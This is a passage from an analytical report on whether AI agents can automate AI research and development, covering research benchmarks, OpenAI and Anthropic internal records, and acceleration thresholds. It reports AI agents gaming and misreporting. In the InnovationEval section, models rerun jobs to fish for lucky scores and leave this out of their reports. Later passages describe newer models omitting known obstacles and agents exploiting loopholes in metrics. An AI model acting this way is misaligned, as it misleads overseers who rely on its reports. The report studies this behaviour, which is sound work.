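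The first two tasks are the closest to the post-training of a frontier model, and the agents hardly improved them. Each configuration was attempted only once, so even the few successes could be luck. The largest gains came when agents changed the kind of task they were doing. A program can calculate the best moves in the puzzles, so the agents with perfect scores generated many boards, labelled the best moves and trained the model to imitate them. In the weight-removal task, the original method deletes weights in a single pass, and one agent added two rounds of training afterwards.

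The rules allowed both changes, and a good engineer might have made them. But a developer model at the frontier rarely has a program that can already produce the right answers, so the perfect puzzle scores are weak evidence that it could improve reinforcement learning at the frontier. The puzzle scores also had a large effect on the averages. Without them, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205.

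Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the run proceeded, such as its length, its settings or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model being trained learned, by altering its goal, the examples or feedback it received, or the rule for adjusting its weights. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the difference might partly reflect stronger systems being more likely to try changing how a model learns, because nobody assigned agents to a group at random.

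Between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. A team that tests a developer model at low effort could conclude that it can't do algorithmic research when it hasn't attempted any. More effort does not always help. Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at medium effort but 0.190 at the second-highest, mainly because it found the puzzle solution in one attempt and missed it in the other. The model calls for all 290 attempts cost $5,334, not counting the chips, so repeating them would be affordable.

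### Finding a method that people have already found

An agent can score well on AI4AI-Bench by adjusting an existing method, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that the agent starts with a strong existing post-training method and has to invent something better. Its result is compared with a human invention published too late to be in the model's training data. For the first version, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the human invention, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

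Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the permitted part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique produced no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They reran almost identical training jobs and kept the luckiest scores, which is the selection effect described earlier. Fable wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

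Newer models appeared before Epoch AI had finished. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's score, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem, because the models also had trouble making a known idea work.

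A direct test could include the same three conditions, since a developer model that fails even when given the successful recipe needs better execution more than creativity. The fairest comparison is between Fable 5 with and without the paper. Astra and Sol differ in general ability as well as in what they remember, so memory alone may not explain Astra's higher score.

The 15% figure is hard to interpret because Epoch AI measured the agents against a human project that had succeeded. Many research projects produce nothing, and researchers rarely publish those. Suppose, using invented figures, that one human team in five would match SDPO with 3,000 chip-hours and the other four would gain nothing. The average human team would then achieve 20% of the gain, only slightly more than Sol. Testing human teams with the same starting point and budget would show how the agents compare with a typical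 team. Epoch AI would also need more than one target paper, since a model could be unusually bad at one kind of invention.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used a similar design in ResearchGym, a benchmark based on five papers. They kept each paper's data, starting methods and scoring code but withheld its proposed method. An agent running on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, improved on the starting methods in 1 of 15 evaluations. In *MLRC-Bench*, from 2025, the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the starting methods and the best human entries in machine-learning research contests. These benchmarks and InnovationEval use different problems and scores, so comparing their results can't establish a trend. Owen and Bye still believe recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

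Reusing the same task allows fair comparison between models, but later models may have been trained on the answer. Choosing a new target paper for each generation prevents this, but a higher score may then only mean that the new paper was easier to match. One remedy would be to test both the old and new models on each new paper, provided that it was published after both models' training data ends.

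### Answering an open question

The agents in all these tasks knew which number they had to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

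The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, chips for experiments and full web access. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to patch only one software fault. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

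The research went wrong early. The agent working on the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the table question tried several signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on that question, called this "a huge leap". Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after tests on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

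The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but did not reconsider their choice of data or method. A developer model with this habit might spend months refining a training recipe that it should have abandoned. The AI reviewers may not be good judges, since both papers were bad and giving them low marks doesn't show that the reviewers could recognise a good one.

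Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to fake or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Agents behaved very differently in the CIFAR-10 and SDPO tasks. A likely reason is that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no number they could raise by rerunning a job, but the models, harnesses and instructions also differed between the studies.

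Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness produced nearly all the same failures, so the model or harness probably doesn't explain the result. Blind review would remove the graders' bias but bring other problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a rerun. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

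The method is also laborious. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. Expert labour accounts for most of the expense of an open-ended task, so a company can't run one on every new version of a model as easily as it can run a speed test.

### What a high score implies about building a successor

Each type of task covers some of the decisions in a direct test, and people make the rest beforehand.

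| Task | What people supply | What the agent supplies | Part of successor-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and Anthropic's speed task | Working code, a target and a timer | A faster program | Making training code efficient |
| AI4AI-Bench | A training method and a quick substitute score | Changes that hold up in a longer run | Improving the recipe before the final run |
| InnovationEval | A strong existing method and a score | A new method | Inventing training techniques |
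| Shadow evaluation | A research question | Hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | Choosing experiments and judging results |

In none of them does the agent choose the question, divide a large budget between competing projects or work for months.

Clark bases his forecast on scores rising together across many benchmarks, whatever the flaws of each. These include tests of fixing software, reproducing published research, winning data-science contests and training small models. He also observes that weak early results have often improved very quickly. On CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He concludes that AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but leaves open how much of AI research it can automate.

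Combining benchmarks does make the evidence stronger, as long as their errors are independent. Suppose each benchmark misjudges a model's ability to build a successor by an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average error over *n* benchmarks is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

If ρ is 0.5 (an invented value), six benchmarks reduce the error to 0.76σ, and a hundred only to 0.71σ. Clark's benchmarks probably share an error, because in nearly all of them people have already defined the problem and what counts as success. A few more shadow evaluations could therefore add a lot to the estimate, which another coding benchmark would barely improve.

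For three models, success at a narrower task was a poor guide to success at a wider one. Claude Fable 5 beat the CIFAR-10 record but failed to improve on the starting method in InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol came second of six systems in AI4AI-Bench but reached only 15% of the gain from SDPO. Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research papers, but neither was fit to publish. However, nobody has yet given a large set of models the same series of tasks.

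The AI researcher Nathan Lambert set out an opposing view before Clark published his forecast. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that raising one metric is a very different skill from balancing many, and that the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at anything else. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searches automatically for better network designs and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his own work.

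Lambert accepts that agents will soon automate basic model research as well as engineering. He disputes that this will make progress take off, because adding more agents brings diminishing returns and people will still decide who gets the chips. His argument about metrics fits what happened when Qwen3.8-27B trained itself to answer factual questions and lost 12 points on science. But agents may still be able to balance goals. If a company can say how much of one skill it would trade for another, it can combine many goals into a single score, which agents are good at raising. The hard part is then choosing the weights and noticing losses in skills the score leaves out.

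A fixed task could test Lambert's claim cheaply. The agent would have to improve one skill of a small model without damaging any of twenty other skills by more than a set amount. The experimenters would tell the agent ten of the twenty and keep the others secret. An agent that protected all twenty, including those it wasn't told about, would have understood the purpose of the score rather than just followed it.

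Fulcrum drew a different lesson from its own experiment, in which it had to spend considerable effort closing loopholes in a task that takes two seconds to run. It expects this effort to grow with the complexity of the task. Agents tend to satisfy a metric in the least impressive way available. Training a frontier model would require many intermediate goals, and Fulcrum doubts that people could specify all of them tightly enough to prevent loopholes. It considers this tendency to meet the letter of a task but miss its purpose one of the main barriers to recursive self-improvement, and thinks it may come from training on automatically checked answers.

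If Fulcrum is right, high scores on fixed tasks overstate a model's ability to work alone, because every score depends partly on the people who made the task hard to game. In a direct test, people would either have to do that work at each stage, which counts as human help, or let the developer model set its own intermediate goals. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the loosest goals and gamed the least, failing through poor judgement, which is a reason to doubt that loose goals always lead to gaming. Task length alone may therefore matter less than whether the agent can keep rerunning something until the score improves.

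Kirgis and colleagues say a larger unknown is how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving results on well-defined measures, as Clark believes, the narrow tasks cover most of the work, and rising scores on them are a serious warning. If progress depends on the kinds of choices that agents made badly in the shadow evaluations, the same scores mostly predict faster engineering.

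Experimenters could check which tasks predict success by giving several models both the fixed tasks and a small direct test the size of Mirendil's project. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so a task would have less than a 1% chance of matching the direct test's ranking by luck. The models should have similar general ability. If each were newer and better than the last, almost any benchmark would rank them correctly, even one unrelated to AI research.

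## Using records of real AI development

AI companies already build each new model with help from earlier ones, and their records of this work can substitute for a direct test. The records cover development at full scale, including faults and interruptions, and cost little extra to collect. But they cover only one of the five arms of the full experiment described earlier, the mixed arm, in which people work with the model. No company has reported running a second laboratory without AI alongside its main one, so anyone using the records has to guess how much the people would have achieved without AI.

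### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

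The rate depends heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. "Environments" are simulated settings used to train or test models.

| Task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
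| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

TechRadar gives the rates for some broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

A company can tolerate a 35% success rate at launching training runs because an engineer can finish the job when an agent fails. In the strictest direct test, the developer model would have to notice its own failure and try again. If its attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 73% of the time. But an agent that has misunderstood how the cluster works will probably make the same mistake each time.

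Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from a change in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers delegated only coding in March, and monitoring made up 39% of the tasks by October, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. This example is extreme, but a shift in that direction is plausible. OpenAI found in September that agents' output had grown notably in technical help and monitoring, the two categories at the top of the table. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and more demanding tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' progress.

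OpenAI could remove part of this bias by calculating the success rate for each type of work in both months, then weighting each type by its share of the work in March. That would still miss changes within a type, since October's coding tasks may be harder than March's. A better check would be to save a sample of March's tasks, with the code as it stood then, and give them to October's agents. The testers would have to leave out tasks whose solutions the newer models could have seen in training.

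For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The outcome of a decision about research direction can stay uncertain for months, so success rates calculated this way mostly describe work that someone can check quickly. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the report.

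Some of the evidence comes from the agents' own reports on their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models it released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A classifier that relied on such reports would count some failures as successes, and would do so more often with the newer models.

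### Who had the ideas

A success rate measures how well agents do what researchers ask of them, but not who decided what was worth doing. To find that out, OpenAI interviewed its researchers about the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

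These interviews are fairly good evidence that Codex made some useful research suggestions, because researchers usually want credit for their own ideas and these researchers gave Codex part of it. However, OpenAI sells Codex and gains from a reputation for inventive agents. The interviews also indicate which stages of the work had changed. They are poor evidence of a trend because they compare only two models, released about two months apart.

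These records cannot show how much of a model's improvement was due to Codex. Suppose the researcher whose idea needed a change would have added nothing to the model's ECI with the original idea, but added 2 points with the change Codex suggested (these figures are invented). The gain depended on both the researcher and Codex, so all of it could be credited to either one. If a colleague would have suggested the same change a week later, Codex only brought the gain forward by a week.

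People also tend to remember the ideas that worked, and an agent may have proposed many others that researchers spent days rejecting. On the other hand, an agent that implements someone's idea makes dozens of small choices about settings and data, and some of those may have mattered more than anybody noticed. An agent that is said to have "helped to implement" an idea could therefore have contributed a lot.

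In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, which fits the view that people still choose the direction. This is weak support because agents could make decisions in few words.

OpenAI staff believe they are still better than the agents at recognising which ideas are worth testing. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that the advantage would last.

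Anthropic has studied such judgements in a more controlled way. It searched its researchers' sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when the person had taken a detour, and found 129. It showed Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview 64%.

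With 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about 8 points either way. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so the result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. It is more useful for comparing models. Adding moments when the researcher had chosen well would show how often a model would have made a good plan worse.

The same method could help attribute ideas more accurately to people or agents. OpenAI could save a project's state just before a breakthrough, then give copies to researchers working without agents and to agents working alone. If several groups of researchers found the idea within days, Codex's suggestion had saved little time. Small training runs with and without the idea would show how much it helped.

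### Anthropic's index and staff survey

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which corresponds to level 4 on the Epoch AI scale described earlier. In August 2026, the share was 26%.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The ratings might give Claude too much credit, or miss decisions that people made in meetings and never wrote down. A constant error would distort the level of the index but not the trend. The trend would be unreliable if Anthropic changed the rating model between months. To check, Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of work without knowing which month each item came from, and use one model to re-rate every month's work.

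The index also depends on what counts as work. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for jobs they would otherwise never have done, such as building exploratory tools and making long-postponed repairs. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that one engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Suppose people do 100 units of research, and Claude adds 35 units of useful but low-priority work. If the index counted all of it equally, Claude would lead 26% of the work (35 ÷ 135) without taking over any of the original research.

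At the other extreme, suppose that all of the 26% is necessary work and that it needs no human time when Claude leads it. If nothing else changed, the staff would need 74% of their former time, a speedup of about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded the extra repairs and tools.

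Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People who use AI every day have to imagine how they would work without it, and their guesses can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, AI slowed experienced open-source developers down, although they believed it had sped them up. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

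Research also depends on chips, so even if the fourfold figure is correct for staff output, total research effort would rise by less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If, as they assume, each input matters in proportion to its share of spending, a fourfold rise in staff output multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Doubling research effort would take an eightfold rise in staff output. These figures are only a rough guide, because the estimate dates from 2024 and the staff's share has probably changed as spending on chips has grown.

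### Why the causes are hard to separate

The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. It had risen along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcounts at frontier companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

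A small model shows why this prevents attribution. Suppose

experiments ∝ compute^*a* × agent use^*b*

where *a* and *b* measure how much each input matters. Over a year, compute triples, agent use rises tenfold and the number of experiments triples (invented figures). Then *a* and *b* must satisfy

*a* × ln 3 + *b* × ln 10 = ln 3

One solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means the agents contributed nothing. Another is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.48, which means they caused the whole increase. A third, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.24, gives equal credit and fits just as well. More months of data would not distinguish between these solutions if both inputs kept growing at the same steady rates.

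Comparing researchers with one another has a similar problem. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. If those running at least sixteen achieved more, the reason may be that they had more chips, more experience or projects that were easier to divide.

An event that changed only one input would help. OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 changed the researchers' tools, their working methods and the allocation of chips together, so they don't meet this condition. An outage that stopped the coding agents while the training cluster kept running would come closer. But researchers could postpone the work that needed agents and catch up the next day, so a short outage would reveal little about the effect of losing agents for months.

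Treating computing power as a separate cause also leaves out part of AI's effect. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this as an economic feedback loop. An experiment with a fixed number of chips excludes this loop. That is right for measuring how well AI does research, but it understates how much AI speeds up the company.

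### Thresholds for acceleration

Two companies have set thresholds that resemble the result of a direct test. Anthropic's is a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress attributable to AI. In the terms used for the direct test, this compares the mixed team with a human team:

AI-attributable acceleration = actual rate of progress ÷ rate with the same staff and chips but no AI

Nobody has observed the rate in the denominator, and it may differ greatly from the company's past rate. Suppose a company's models have gained 14 ECI points a year for several years. If ideas are getting harder to find, its staff alone might now manage only 7 points a year, and AI would already have doubled the pace without any visible change in the trend. If instead the company reached 28 points a year only because it bought far more chips, its progress would have doubled but the AI-attributable acceleration would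 be 1.

This makes capability trends hard to use as evidence for or against the threshold. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two estimates use different versions of the index and cover different periods. thezvi thinks OpenAI's index has too few data points to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is above the trend. He also says a change in Anthropic's trend may partly reflect the company catching up with OpenAI in capability and resources.

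The rough calculations above give a speedup of 1.35 from the index and 1.6 from the staff survey, both below 2. They use data from August and March and leave out much that could raise or lower the result, so they cannot rule out that Anthropic had reached its threshold by November.

OpenAI defines its levels in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research and development, shown by either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI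 framework* (Buntz, 2025) quotes OpenAI's concern in the document about a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D".

OpenAI judged an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to customers that reaches High, while GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for everyday work, does not. Astra and Sol have similar scores on OpenAI's capability index, so a general score would have been a poor way to decide whether each model reaches High.

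OpenAI's evidence included five fixed tasks like those in the previous section. The model had to find out why real research experiments at OpenAI failed, write faster code for a chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, and compete on data-science problems. thezvi considers these tests too few to assess the model well on their own, but adequate when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

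OpenAI also polled its researchers with a question very close to the definition of High, which suggests that the 2025 standard was still in use. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. The poll measures only preference, and a researcher might prefer the model because it starts work at once and needs no management, even if an engineer would contribute more over a year.

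The fivefold speedup in OpenAI's definition of Critical is easier to check than Anthropic's threshold, because it compares the present with a period that OpenAI has already recorded. But it is weaker evidence of AI's contribution, because computing power has also grown since then. The world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or almost elevenfold in two years. A company whose own stock grew that fast could build a new generation much faster than in 2024 with little help from its models. OpenAI would therefore still need a control to show that AI had caused a fivefold speedup.

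### Data that laboratories could release

Cunningham and colleagues list the information that would help outsiders estimate how strong the feedback loop is. They believe companies could publish most of it. The table gives the items most directly related to AI's contribution to research.

| Data to release | What outsiders have now | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | How fast algorithms are improving |
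| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Total headcount | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on experimental compute, by area and over time | Totals for a few companies | How far a shortage of experiments holds back automated research |
| Spending on agents for research, by area and over time | Almost nothing | How much a more capable model adds to research effort |
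| Total research spending each year, with an index of input prices | Compute spending for a few companies | How fast research effort as a whole is growing |
| Trials that measure the productivity gained from a more capable model | Staff estimates of their own productivity | How much a better model raises research output |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Benchmark scores | What each kind of team achieves for the same money |
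| Staff interviews about AI's weaknesses in research | A few case studies | Which parts of research still need people |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Mostly estimates at a single size | Whether new algorithms need larger training runs to pay off |

OpenAI's reports have begun to fill some of these gaps. Its figures on agent use give spending at list prices for the median researcher and the heaviest users, but the calculation needs a single percentage, the total cost of agent use as a share of all research spending. The interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra are a first attempt to fill another gap, the share of technical advances that AI produces.

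Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a simple way to learn how far agents can make up for a shortage of chips. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they answered 10%, 50% and 100%, agents that only acted as extra researchers would add little until the company bought more chips. The answers would be opinions, but managers have some basis for them because they regularly make decisions about staff and chips.

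A trial of a more capable model would do more than anything else in the table to replace the missing control. When a company has a new model ready for internal use, it could give the model to a random half of its research teams and have the rest keep the old one for two months. Both halves would have the same quota of chips. Nobody would have to work without agents, which OpenAI's staff said they would give up a large share of their resources to avoid. The difference in output between the halves would measure the new model's effect, which the company could compare with the 15% per ECI point needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

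The number of teams limits what such a trial can detect. Suppose a company has 40 teams, and the natural logarithm of their output has a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure). The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 56%. Detecting a 15% gain with the same reliability would take about 400 teams, more than a company is likely to have. The trial would therefore work better for a large step between models than for a small one. At the threshold, a model that was 6 points better would multiply research productivity by about 2.3, which 40 teams would be enough to detect.

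The company would have to decide beforehand how to measure output. Counting lines of code or experiments would favour the teams with the new model even if most of their extra work was useless. A better measure is how much each team's accepted changes improve a standard training recipe. Teams would also have to keep their findings to themselves until the trial ended, since a useful discovery by one group would soon help the other.
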